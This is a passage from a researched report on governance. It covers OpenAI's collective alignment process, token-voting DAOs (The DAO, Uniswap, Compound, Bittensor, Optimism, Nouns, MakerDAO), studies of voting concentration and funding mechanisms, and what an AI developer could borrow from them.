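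The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. The reviewers had reason to look beyond the rankings, because someone who judges a single persuasive political message may see no harm in it, while the company has to consider the effect of its model writing millions. But OpenAI also had the final word on every disagreement, including those where a stricter rule might have driven users away. It did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

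OpenAI promised to include the adopted changes in the next version of the Model Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes affected guidance on political content. The change to the rules is documented, but the study did not compare a model's behaviour before and after it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the company's investments in public feedback. The process does not let participants delay a model, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, or require the company to consult them before it next rewrites the Spec.

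## Organisations governed by token votes

In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote on shared funds or software rules, and a program can carry out the result without a manager's approval, whereas Facebook chose whether to follow its users' votes. Members usually vote with tokens, which are digital units they can buy and sell, and each token normally counts as one vote. DAOs managed about $12 billion in early 2023, according to *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023).

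### From proposal to execution

A DAO's rules are smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. Most of the DAOs in the studies below use the Ethereum blockchain. A proposal to pay a team of programmers, for example, typically goes through five stages:

1. Supporters test the idea on a forum. ENS, a service that replaces long blockchain addresses with readable names, starts with an optional "temperature check" and then a written draft.
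2. A member submits the exact transaction that the software will run if the vote succeeds. At Uniswap, a token exchange with a billion governance tokens, this takes the backing of 2.5 million votes.
3. Token holders vote, either themselves or through a delegate.
4. The software checks whether the proposal has a majority and has reached the quorum, the minimum number of votes. At Uniswap a proposal needs 40 million votes to pass, or 4% of all tokens.
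5. The approved transaction waits in a queue, often for a few days, and then takes effect.

Holders who delegate their votes still own their tokens, may sell them at any time and can switch delegates. In most DAOs a holder can name only one delegate, who cannot pass the votes on. Many DAOs also require holders who want to cast their own votes to name themselves as delegate first, a step people often miss. Feichtinger and colleagues found that almost 30% of the votes at ENS on an average day came from accounts with no voting power.

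The waiting period gives members time to spot a harmful transaction. But Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that a delay achieves little unless someone has the power to cancel the transaction. Many DAOs give that power to a small committee, which can act much faster than a full vote, but members have to trust it.

### The DAO in 2016

The first prominent example was The DAO, a venture capital fund on Ethereum that had no managers and whose token holders were to choose investments by vote. Its token sale in spring 2016 raised about 11.5 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from more than 18,000 holders. This was worth roughly $150 million at the time.

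In June, before the fund had invested anything, an attacker exploited a flaw in its software and moved out about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total. The DAO's rules happened to stop the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, but they gave token holders no way to reverse the transfer.

Ethereum's developers proposed changing Ethereum instead. They released software that moved the ether to a new account, from which The DAO's token holders could withdraw it. Ether holders favoured the change in an informal, non-binding poll. The decision belonged to the people whose computers ran Ethereum, and most of them installed the new software in July. Those who refused continued the original blockchain, which survives separately as Ethereum Classic.

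The DAO's investors got their money back because people outside the organisation overrode what its software had done. Opponents objected that this rewrote Ethereum's history, when a blockchain's main attraction was that nobody could alter the record to help a favoured group. Members of a DAO therefore depend on the people who run the underlying blockchain, who can undo the DAO's decisions if enough of them agree. Those people rarely have reason to intervene, but The DAO held around a seventh of all ether, so its failure threatened Ethereum itself. They have not altered the record for the victims of later, larger thefts.

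### Counting the holders who control a vote

Researchers commonly use two measures of how concentrated votes are. The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one of many holders has everything. For n holders with holdings x₁ to xₙ and an average holding of x̄, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The top line adds up the differences between every pair of holders. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have more than half the votes.

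Suppose six people hold 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% and 10% of a DAO's tokens. The differences between their holdings, counting each pair twice, add up to 300. Dividing that by 2 × 36 × 16.67 = 1,200 gives a Gini coefficient of 0.25. The tokens are therefore spread much more equally than wealth in most countries, for which Feichtinger and colleagues put the coefficient between 0.7 and 0.85. But the two largest holders have 55% of the votes, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 and together they can decide every vote.

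If the DAO now gives a trivial number of tokens to 994 more people, the Gini coefficient rises above 0.99, even though the same two holders remain in charge. The Nakamoto coefficient is therefore the better guide to control, and a Gini coefficient near 1 may only mean that a DAO has many tiny holders.

Both measures assume that everyone votes. If only the holders with 25% and 15% vote, turnout is 40% and the 25% holder wins alone. In general, when holders of a fraction t of the tokens vote, slightly more than t/2 of all tokens is enough to win, if turnout meets the quorum.

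Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, measured this effect at Uniswap and Compound, a lending service, between November 2019 and March 2022. On average, less than 15% of the tokens in circulation took part in a vote, so 7.5% would have been enough to win. The 7.5% figure assumes that the winning votes come from the usual voters. A newcomer who bought tokens from people who never voted would need more than 15% if all the usual voters were opposed, but far less if they were divided.

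### What studies of DAOs have found

Fritsch and colleagues found that 8 delegates held a majority of the delegated votes at Compound in March 2022, 11 at Uniswap and 18 at ENS. Feichtinger and colleagues extended the work to 21 DAOs, using data up to 31 January 2023. In 17 of them, fewer than ten delegates held a majority, and in more than half, three or fewer did. The table shows five of the DAOs. "Broadly backed" delegates are those who did not get most of their votes from a single holder.

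| DAO | Holders with a majority of tokens | Delegates with a majority of votes | Votes held by broadly backed delegates | Average share of delegated votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | 94 | 19 | 55.9% | 39.2% |
| Gitcoin (funds open-source software) | 42 | 10 | 43.7% | 28.6% |
| Uniswap | 30 | 11 | 6.1% | 20.9% |
| Compound | 25 | 6 | 0.0% | 32.2% |
| Strike (lending) | 1 | 1 | – | 62.2% |

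Strike had the highest turnout of the five because a single account made every proposal and cast every vote on all but the first few. It voted with exactly 131,000 tokens, just above the quorum of 130,000. High turnout therefore doesn't show broad participation unless many people hold the votes.

ENS and Gitcoin spread their votes more widely, probably because they gave tokens only to people who named a delegate. In an average ENS vote, about 60% of token holders took part directly or through a delegate. The rule was expensive because every delegation on Ethereum costs a fee, and fees were very high when ENS distributed its tokens in November 2021. The study gives two figures for the cost of ENS's governance transactions, $3.5 million and $6.5 million, while no other DAO in the sample spent more than $300,000. Uniswap's users also paid nearly $3 million in extra fees on ordinary transfers,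 because each transfer requires an update to the voting record.

Small holders did take part at Uniswap, but with almost no effect. Some 47% of the votes there carried less than one token each.

In the newest study, which covers the most DAOs in this kind of detail, Madhwal and colleagues examined 54 DAOs in October 2026, with data on individual delegates for 52. In the median DAO, the largest delegate held about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest held about 98%. Two delegates were enough for a majority. Votes cast came to about 4.3% of all tokens.

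Quorums gave little protection against this concentration. In 24 of the 38 DAOs whose quorum was within reach, the largest delegate could meet it alone. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was higher than the total delegated vote, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated. A high quorum can therefore block every proposal without forcing the largest voters to seek wider support. Madhwal and colleagues add that a delegate who meets the quorum alone can still lose if enough others vote no.

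The studies do not show whether DAOs have become more or less concentrated over time. Feichtinger and colleagues found a slight trend towards wider distribution up to 2023, and the lower figures for 2026 come from a different set of DAOs that includes inactive ones. *Navigating the Research Landscape of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) warns against drawing broad conclusions from early studies that used a tiny fraction of available votes. But every sample suggests that a small group holds a majority.

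Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, looked for causes. They selected 48 active DAOs with large treasuries and analysed their software and token holdings as of September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power. Three features of the rules contributed:

- In 36 of the DAOs, holders must register before they can vote. On average only 21% of eligible tokens were registered. Many of the rest sat with exchanges or in lending services, which often cannot or do not vote on their customers' behalf.
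- Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, for as long as four years if they want full voting power. Many holders use an intermediary that locks the tokens for them, gives them a tradable substitute and keeps the votes. One such intermediary, Convex, holds 53% of the votes at the exchange Curve.
- In about a fifth of the DAOs, delegation raised the ten largest voters' share by more than five percentage points. At Gitcoin the increase was 19.5 points.

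Letting exchanges vote with their customers' tokens would raise turnout, but it might also give the exchanges control. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges should instead pass the votes back to their customers, as stockbrokers increasingly do.

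Concentration matters less if large and small holders want the same things. Fritsch and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and on one at Uniswap. This is somewhat reassuring, but proposals that large holders dislike may never reach a vote, because small holders cannot gather enough support to submit them.

Insiders can also decide token votes or profit from them. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues, 2023) found that in at least 7.54% of DAOs, contributors, such as the developers and administrators who run a project, held enough votes on average to decide the outcome. Token holdings also shifted shortly before 1,202 of the 8,116 votes that the study checked. Some buyers may have cared about the proposal, but others may have bought tokens for influence and planned to sell them afterwards.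 *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of research on DAOs, cites a finding that people who managed proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information.

### Beanstalk and Compound

Anyone who can buy a DAO's tokens gains votes in it, and its treasury may be worth more than the votes needed to empty it. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, 10 of which relied on tokens the attacker had bought on the open market.

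In April 2022, an attacker took the reserves of Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to hold its value at one dollar. The attacker borrowed around $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few moments, used it to obtain more than two-thirds of the votes, approved a proposal that transferred the reserves, and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, and the attacker kept less than half of it. An emergency rule, meant to let members fix urgent problems quickly, allowed a two-thirds majority to act immediately, so nobody had time to respond between the decisive vote and the payment.

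The dispute at Compound in July 2024 was slower and less clear-cut. A group led by a large trader known as Humpy had built up a big block of votes. It proposed moving 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product it had created. The proposal passed by roughly 682,000 votes to 634,000. Compound has 10 million tokens, so holders of less than 7% of them approved the transfer.

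Compound's waiting period kept the money in place for a few more days. After an outcry, the group agreed to drop the proposal in return for a plan to pay part of Compound's income to people who locked up their tokens. Critics called the episode an attack. The group's supporters replied that it had followed the rules and that the proposal would have earned a return on idle tokens. Both descriptions are accurate, because Compound's rules let a majority act in its own interest as freely as in the interest of all members.

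Locking tokens before a vote makes such tactics riskier, because voters cannot sell before the market reacts to what they have done. Pahari and colleagues found no attack with bought tokens at any of the DAOs that require locking. But intermediaries such as Convex have gathered the votes at these DAOs, so the rule replaces the danger of bought votes with that of concentrated voting power. Other defences, such as a second house with a veto or a right for dissenters to leave with their share, change the voting system.

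### What defenders say

Defenders of token voting reply that delegation resembles representation. Most citizens don't study every bill, so they elect people to do it for them. ENS is evidence for the comparison, since delegates with broad backing hold more than half of its votes. DAO members can also replace a delegate at any time, while citizens usually have to wait for the next election.

At Uniswap and Compound, delegates who each speak for one rich holder have over 90% of the votes. Such a delegate is more like the holder's agent than a representative of many voters. Delegation also tends to favour well-connected people. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) cites research in which people with ties to major venture capital firms attracted a disproportionate share of Uniswap's delegated votes.

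A second reply is that anyone can inspect the records, which is a real advantage. Researchers could count the votes behind every Uniswap decision, while outsiders waited about three years to read the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust. But the records don't show who controls each address. One person can use several addresses, which makes control look more widely spread than it is, and an exchange can hold thousands of customers' tokens at a single address. Open records are also hard to interpret without an explanation of the rules. *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (2024) reports that 99% of the DAOs it examined did not document how their governance worked. It also identifies 665 DAOs in which unknown parties could control special functions of the voting software.

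DAOs have far lower turnout than American companies, where Fritsch and colleagues put shareholder participation at about 70%. Defenders of DAOs note that most shareholders of listed companies pay little attention to votes either. Some of the gap in turnout comes from tokens that cannot vote because they are locked or held by an exchange, but excluding them would not bring a typical DAO's turnout close to 70%.

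The comparison is fairer on the concentration of voting power, since Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of its general vote. But a company's directors decide on its payments, and a court can hold them responsible for giving its money away. In a DAO, the majority can often make the payment itself, and most countries have not settled what large token holders owe to small ones.

### Bittensor

The largest attempt to apply these ideas to AI is Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for AI work. Jacob Steeves, a former Google engineer, founded it in 2019. According to Fortune (2025), its tokens had a total market value of $2.7 billion by December 2025, and its supporters presented it as a decentralised alternative to the big technology companies.

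Bittensor consists of many subnets, each a separate market for one kind of work, such as answering prompts or storing data. "Miners" do the work and "validators" score it. Validators need a stake of TAO, which they or their supporters deposit. The software finds the median score, weighted by stake, and trims scores that stray from it. Suppose three validators hold 60%, 25% and 15% of the stake and give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The weighted median is 0.2, so the largest validator's low score prevails although the other two disagree. The miner's pay depends on the trimmed scores, and validators earn more when their scores are close to the consensus.

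Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. The average Gini coefficient was 0.98. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a 51% majority, which would let them control the scoring if they worked together.

Lui and Sun also tested whether pay followed quality, using correlations, where 1 means that two quantities rise in perfect step and 0 means no such link. Validators' rewards had a correlation of about 0.80 to 0.95 with their stake, which is unsurprising because the rules deliberately pay them partly for it. More troublingly, miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their own stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with how highly validators trusted their work (0.10 to 0.30).

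These findings need some caution because Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, and validators' trust is an imperfect measure of whether work is good. The rules have also changed since the study, when miners and validators each received 41% of new TAO, the subnet's creator received 18%, and the 64 largest validators decided how much went to each subnet. Market prices now largely determine each subnet's share. Since October 2026, according to Bittensor's *Releases*, a subnet's owner can choose how to divide that share, as long as miners get at least a third.

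TAO holders can therefore influence where money goes by choosing which validators and subnets to back, but they have no vote on the rules. Under an earlier system, described in Bittensor's *Governance* (2024), a Senate of the largest delegates approved proposals from three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network. The documentation argued at the time that this allowed "any holder within the network to be represented". Developers have since removed the Senate from the software. The current version of *Governance* states that "there is no on-chain voting today" and that three foundation keys control upgrades and other protocol changes.

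Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a planned replacement. Up to 20 selected people could make proposals, and two of the three members of a committee called the Triumvirate would have to approve them. Up to 32 large stakeholders and subnet owners would then have a day or two to object. A proposal would take effect unless at least 51% voted against it, so staying silent would help it pass, as it did in Facebook's votes. The plan would add a check on the foundation but still give ordinary TAO holders no direct vote. As of August 2026 it was not in operation, and Bittensor's listed upgrades up to October do not include it.

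Control of Bittensor became a public dispute in April 2026, when Covenant AI, one of its most prominent developers, left the network. Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves of cutting off payments to Covenant's subnets, restricting its moderation rights and selling tokens to put pressure on it. Dare called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*), and TAO fell 15%. The next day, The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reported that Steeves denied having the power to suspend payments. Bittensor's own documents support Dare's general complaint about central control, but they do not show that Steeves used that control against Covenant.

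The best evidence of a public benefit also comes from Covenant AI. Before it left, it trained a language model, Covenant-72B, with more than 70 independent contributors using ordinary hardware. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, calls this the largest decentralised training run of its kind. If such methods keep improving, people without a giant data centre could build capable models, which would reduce the power of a few large companies. This benefit comes from spreading out the work, which did not depend on token holders having a vote.

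Bittensor offers much less evidence that token holders will restrain a developer. It rewards work that validators score highly and subnets that investors value, and its published rules include no reward for delaying a dangerous model. A team that stopped work for six months of safety testing would risk losing its income to competitors on the same network.

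## Metagovernance experiments in online organisations

When token voting leaves a few large holders in charge, members can try to redesign the voting system. This is a form of metagovernance, which covers how a group designs and revises its rules for making rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel prize for studying how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water, distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules cover everyday conduct, such as how many fish each household may catch. Collective-choice rules determine how the group sets those everyday rules, perhaps by a majority vote at a yearly meeting. Constitutional rules govern who may take part in that process and how the group can change it.

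In a DAO, paying a programmer is an everyday decision, the quorum is a collective-choice rule, and the power to change the quorum is constitutional. The higher levels matter because a high quorum protects members only if a smaller group cannot lower it. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports a dispute over this at Abracadabra, a cryptocurrency project. A proposal to close the project passed on its second attempt in October 2026, after the quorum had fallen from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000.

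People in crypto also use "metagovernance" in a narrower sense, for one organisation voting with tokens it holds in another, as Convex does with its majority of the votes at Curve. Whoever controls the first organisation can then steer the second with other people's tokens. *Compound Foundation accused of 'misappropriating' DAO funds* (Harrison, 2026) reports a related dispute at Compound in September 2026. A member accused the Compound Foundation of using about $8.4 million of the DAO's money to buy 344,780 voting tokens and gain more say over two important proposals. The accusation comes from one member, but a purchase of that size could matter a great deal, since it is about seven times the margin by which Compound's disputed 2024 proposal passed.

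### Rules as software

The Metagovernance Project, a research group that Joshua Tan co-founded, works on tools that let online communities build and revise their own institutions. Most online platforms have no software for juries, term limits or formal debates. *Modular Politics* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which set out the idea behind the group's work, proposes small components that communities could combine and carry from one platform to another. For example, a forum might borrow a jury system from one community and an election process from another.

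PolicyKit puts part of this idea into practice. Most online groups run on permissions, which let administrators but not ordinary members do things like ban people. PolicyKit lets a group write procedures instead, such as requiring three randomly chosen members to approve a ban before it takes effect. A program on a server checks each proposed ban against the procedure and carries it out on the group's platform once those members agree. Members can also propose changes to the procedure on a website, and the software handles those changes too.

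*PolicyKit* (2020) demonstrates its software with a range of example policies. These show that the software is flexible, but not that people will turn up for jury duty or that groups will make better decisions. The company that runs the underlying platform still controls it and could cut off the software's access.

### Optimism's two houses

Optimism, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records them there, tried a much larger redesign from 2022. It divided votes between two groups so that wealth would not decide everything:

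- **The Token House** gives votes to holders of Optimism's token, OP, as an ordinary DAO does. It voted on software upgrades and on the councils that awarded grants.
- **The Citizens' House** gave each member one vote, which nobody could buy. It decided who received "retroactive" funding for past work and could veto upgrades that the Token House had passed, as a proposal on the voting site Goverland describes.

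Both houses depended on the Optimism Foundation, the organisation that set up the system. In *Petition to Decentralize*, a delegate, getty.gfxlabs.eth, complained that neither house could execute code and that the Foundation had to create the proposals. According to Optimism's *Guide to Season 9*, control of the main voting software later passed to a separate Security Council. This met part of the complaint, but the Foundation still led most changes to the system.

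### Paying for work after the fact

Optimism based its retroactive funding on the idea that people can agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be. Projects applied with evidence of past work, and citizens divided a fixed sum among them. The table draws mainly on *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by members of LamprosDAO.

| Round | Amount | Voters | How votes set the payments |
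|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | 24 | Sum of the square roots of votes |
| 2 | 10 million OP | 74 | Average vote |
| 3 | 30 million OP | 146 | Median vote, with at least 17 voters per project |
| 4 | 10 million OP | 133 | Scores based on measures of use, with a cap |
| 5 | 8 million OP | 111 | Votes on categories and projects |
| 6 | 2.4 million OP | 178 | As in round 5, with 76 randomly chosen guests |
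| 7 | Up to 16 million OP | – | Voters chose formulas that set the payments |

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme's first four rounds distributed over $100 million. Optimism therefore gave away substantial funds, and people without large token holdings decided who received them.

Round 3 showed the limits of the method. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports 1,594 applicants, of whom reviewers excluded 967, mostly for spam and other rule violations. Voters still had 643 applications to assess, with no standard measure of what each had achieved. Because a project needed 17 votes to receive anything, applicants lobbied voters, and one voter called the round "a bit like a popularity contest". Payments also varied less than Optimism wanted. A project in the top 1% received about 300,000 OP, compared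 with 45,000 OP for the median project. The largest recipient, Protocol Guild, got about 6,000 OP for each of its full-time contributors, while people who applied alone averaged 15,000 OP.

The switch from averages to medians was meant to stop a few extreme votes from setting a payment, but it created a different weakness. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "phantom vote" attack on systems that ignore voters who give a project nothing. Suppose five voters give a project 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 tokens, so the median is 30. If three opponents then give it a tiny fraction of a token each, the middle two of the eight votes are 10 and 20, and the median halves to 15. The average would have fallen less, from 30 to just under 19.

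Briman and colleagues tested the rules from the first four rounds against seven formal standards. None of the four rules met the standard of strategyproofness, which requires that no voter can gain by misreporting their views. Round 2's averages met five of the other six standards, while round 3's medians met none of the seven. The standards do not all matter equally, but the comparison shows that fixing one flaw can introduce several others.

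Later rounds had a narrower scope and relied more on data. That made projects easier to compare, but some valuable work is hard to measure. Carl Cervone's group Open Source Observer, which the programme funded, noted that visible work such as reports tended to earn more than work with deeper, longer-term effects.

### Quadratic funding

The square roots in round 1 came from a family of methods meant to reward broad support. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, with Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl, proposed a version for donations in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018). People donate to a project, and a sponsor tops up the donations until the project has

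F = (Σ√cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the amount that person i gives. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives $100 and the sponsor pays nothing.

The formula corrects a familiar problem. Donors usually give too little to things that everyone can use, because they count only their own benefit. Let Vᵢ(F) be the value of the project to person i when its funding is F, and let S be the sum of everyone's square roots. One more dollar from person i raises F by S/√cᵢ dollars. A self-interested donor keeps giving until that increase is worth exactly one dollar to them, which happens when

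Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / S

Adding this equation up over all donors gives 1 on the right-hand side. The last dollar of funding is therefore worth one dollar to the group as a whole, which is the paper's definition of the best level of funding.

The result depends on each donor being a separate person who acts alone. If someone splits a donation of c equally among k accounts, the formula gives

(k × √(c/k))² = k × c

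A person who divides $100 among 100 fake accounts therefore brings a project $10,000. If that person also runs the project, the $9,900 subsidy is profit. Checking identities stops this trick but not collusion, because the project could give $1 each to 100 real friends and ask them to donate it. Most sponsors have a fixed budget, so honest projects would receive less.

Collusion also works in quadratic voting, the method Optimism used in round 1, and it requires no fake accounts. Yu and colleagues consider two voters who each support a different project. If each has 100 tokens and spends them all on their own favourite, each project gets √100 = 10 votes. If they agree to split their tokens equally between both projects, each project gets √50 + √50, or about 14.1 votes, so the deal gives each voter 41% more influence.

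Gitcoin, which uses quadratic funding for open-source software, held a contest in early 2025 to predict how $1.5 million in grants would be divided. *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* reports that the best of 11 models had an error score of 0.016, against about 0.04 for random guesses, and suggests that such forecasts could help detect anomalies. A project that received ten times its forecast might deserve a check for fake donors, although it might simply be popular. The contest scored predictions of payments, so it did not measure how much money fake donors took.

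### A market that chose grants

A 2025 trial at Optimism gives a clearer idea of how many fake accounts a free online system can attract. It tested futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies through markets in which people bet on the results. The organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, about nine in ten sign-ups, which left 430 forecasters.

The forecasters had to predict which of 22 projects would grow most if each received 100,000 OP. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* measured growth over the 84 days to 12 June by total value locked, the value of the assets users had deposited with a project on Optimism's family of networks. On a site called Butter, forecasters used play money to buy "UP" tokens if they thought a project would beat the current estimate and "DOWN" tokens if they thought it would fall short. The most accurate could win real OP, but nobody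 could lose money, as Optimism explained before the launch. The five projects with the highest estimates won grants.

Optimism's Grants Council ranked the same projects for comparison. Both methods chose Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's top five gained about $32.5 million more in deposits than the council's, mainly because the market chose Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind the fifth. The market also picked the worst performer of all the selected projects. Rocket Pool, which both methods ranked first or second, gained nothing.

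Supporters of such markets have made much stronger claims. *InfoFi Domain*, a report on Gitcoin's forum, says the market's choices gained $61.50 per OP against $0.28 for the council's, or 219 times as much. With 500,000 OP on each side, that is about $31 million against $140,000. A ratio with such a small denominator is unstable, and two more points for Balancer & Beets on the council's scorecard would have removed most of the gap. Optimism concluded more cautiously that the market did at least as well as the council.

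The market's forecasts were poor. They put the five winners' total gain at $239 million, nearly eight times the actual figure. Traders bet with play money, so they could inflate estimates without financial loss, and a project's supporters had a reason to push its estimate up because a high estimate won the grant.

The council was also an awkward comparison group. One member said the council normally examines detailed plans but had received little more than a list of names, and suggested comparing the market with random selection instead. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, a critic from the council objected that "we are not traders". Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process.

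The grants may also not have caused the growth of the projects the market picked. In a follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compared projects just above and below the market's cutoff, where the fifth and sixth had almost identical forecasts. The grants seemed to increase deposits, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for each project's earlier growth. The market may have picked projects that were already doing well. The trial funded only five projects, too few to establish whether the grants made them grow.

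### The Optimism Foundation takes charge

In January 2026 Optimism paused retroactive funding for at least a year. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) explained that coordinating many separate teams had been inefficient and had not increased decentralisation "where it matters". The company OP Labs would lead development, and voters would hold it to account through vetoes instead of allocating money themselves.

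Later that year the Optimism Foundation paused the Citizens' House indefinitely. Its *Governance Update #12* cited low and falling participation, and a shift towards business customers who could protect their interests in other ways. The post also announced plans to close several councils and transfer management of the treasury to the Foundation. Low participation is a fair reason to redesign a voting system, but the pause removed the only house in which votes did not depend on wealth.

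The Token House then voted alone on closing the Grants Council. The Optimism Foundation warned in its *Council Dissolution Proposal* that it would give the council no operational support if members voted to keep it. The research group L2BEAT abstained, saying that it could not endorse the change but that the council could not function without the Foundation's backing.

In August a single late vote redirected 546.9 million OP, worth about $49 million, from future giveaways to users into a fund for business deals. Castro (2026) reports in *Late Vote Flips Optimism's Airdrop Pot into an Enterprise Fund* that the proposal was losing by 10.9 million votes to 9.2 million until a development team cast about 8.5 million for it in the final minutes. The team held about 0.2% of all OP, and its vote moved 12.5% of the supply. According to The Defiant's *Optimism Redirects $49.7 Million Airdrop Reserve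 After Late Deciding Vote*, the team says all its work is funded by Optimism's community organisation. The team therefore had a clear interest in staying on good terms with its funder, though this does not show that anyone bought its vote.

Delegates had asked for more detail on how the Optimism Foundation would spend the tokens. After the vote, the Foundation's *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund* promised yearly totals but kept the terms of individual deals private, because disclosure would weaken the Foundation's bargaining position. Rivals could use those terms, but keeping them private will make it hard for voters to veto a bad deal.

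### Leaving with a share of the money

Members who lose a vote may care less about the result if they can leave and take their share of the treasury. Nouns, a DAO whose members own digital pictures, auctioned one picture a day and put the proceeds into its treasury. Its rules allowed a treasury split if holders of 20% of the pictures asked for one, according to CoinDesk's *NounsDAO Barrels Toward Treasury Split After NFT Holders Rally for ‘Rage Quit’* (2023).

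ChainCatcher's *All DAO organizations are either forking or on the path to forking* reports that holders of 472 of the 846 pictures left with about $27.3 million in September 2023, after complaints about wasteful spending. They were supposed to found a new organisation, but The Defiant's *Nouns NFT Holders Opt To ‘Rage Quit’ Through New Fork* reports that over 60% of them cashed out within days, for nearly $50,000 per picture.

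Many had joined the split for a quick profit. If a picture sells for $40,000 but carries a claim to $50,000 of the treasury, a trader can buy it, leave and gain $10,000. Blockworks' *Nouns DAO fork loses half its treasury in 3 days* describes traders exploiting such a gap. A second split followed a month later.

As promised, the exit right stopped a majority from spending unhappy members' money. It also protects members from an attacker who buys votes to seize a treasury, because they can leave first. But it made Nouns worth more to some holders broken up than intact, and the remaining members lost over half of their budget to people with little interest in the project.

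### Votes that hand power to a few

Token holders sometimes choose central control themselves. MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar, had begun renaming itself Sky, and in November 2024 it asked members whether to bring back the old name. MakerDAO's *Recentering Maker Brand* (2024) offered two options for returning to Maker and, to be fair to opponents of the new name, would combine the votes for both if together they beat Sky.

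That protection made no difference, because 79.3% of the votes favoured Sky, according to The Defiant's *MakerDAO Governance Confirms Sky Rebrand Will Go Ahead*. Nor could a rule for counting votes broaden the decision to more people. CryptoSlate's *MakerDAO community decides to continue Sky rebrand amid centralization concerns in vote* reports that only about 20 participants voted and that four of them had around 80% of the votes.

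Uniswap's reorganisation in December 2025 went further. Uniswap Labs, the company that develops the exchange, and the Uniswap Foundation proposed to move the Foundation's responsibilities to the company, with a budget of 20 million tokens a year. They also proposed to destroy 100 million tokens and use trading fees to destroy more, which tends to raise the value of those that remain. The proposal passed by more than 125 million votes to 742, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Uniswap Community Approves UNIfication Proposal*.

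*Uniswap community passes UNIfication proposal, 100M UNI set to be burnt* (Roy, 2025) describes a package that combined a financial benefit for every token holder with more power for the company. Holders who wanted the benefit had to accept the transfer of power, so the lopsided vote in favour does not show how many would have approved that transfer on its own.

### What an AI developer could borrow

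A DAO's software can carry out the result of a vote because the DAO's money sits on a blockchain. An AI developer's models are files on ordinary servers, its staff can resign, and it gets its computing power through contracts with other companies. A software vote to delay a model would have no effect unless a charter or contract obliged managers to obey it, and a court would have to enforce that obligation.

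An AI developer could still adopt a second house by giving a panel of people with no shares a binding veto over certain releases. The public panels that AI companies have consulted never had such a veto. Optimism's experience suggests that the rules for removing the veto matter as much as the veto itself. The developer's charter could require the panel's consent to any cut in its powers, as the charter of Meta's Oversight Board does. The panel would also need its own staff and money, or managers could let it become inactive and then cite that as a reason to close it.

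Retroactive funding would be easier to adopt because it only requires money. A developer could set aside a fixed sum for outsiders who find dangerous flaws in its models and let independent judges divide it each year. Round 3 shows why the developer should keep the scope narrow and agree on measures beforehand. The prizes would reward useful safety work, but they would not make the developer act on the findings.

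Prediction markets fit decisions about AI releases less well. A market could forecast the number of serious security incidents if a model comes out now and if it comes out after three more months of testing, but the developer can follow only one plan, so nobody learns whether the other forecast was right. The worst accidents are also too rare to give forecasters much practice, and employees could bet on inside information or influence the outcome. A market might still give managers an early warning that their staff are worried, provided staff can bet anonymously.

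An exit right like the one at Nouns could be harmful at an AI developer. If departing members took a copy of the model, they would become a second developer racing against the first. If they took only money, investors who disliked a safety delay could withdraw their share just when the developer was earning less. A developer that had spent its cash on data centres might then have to release the model early to pay them.
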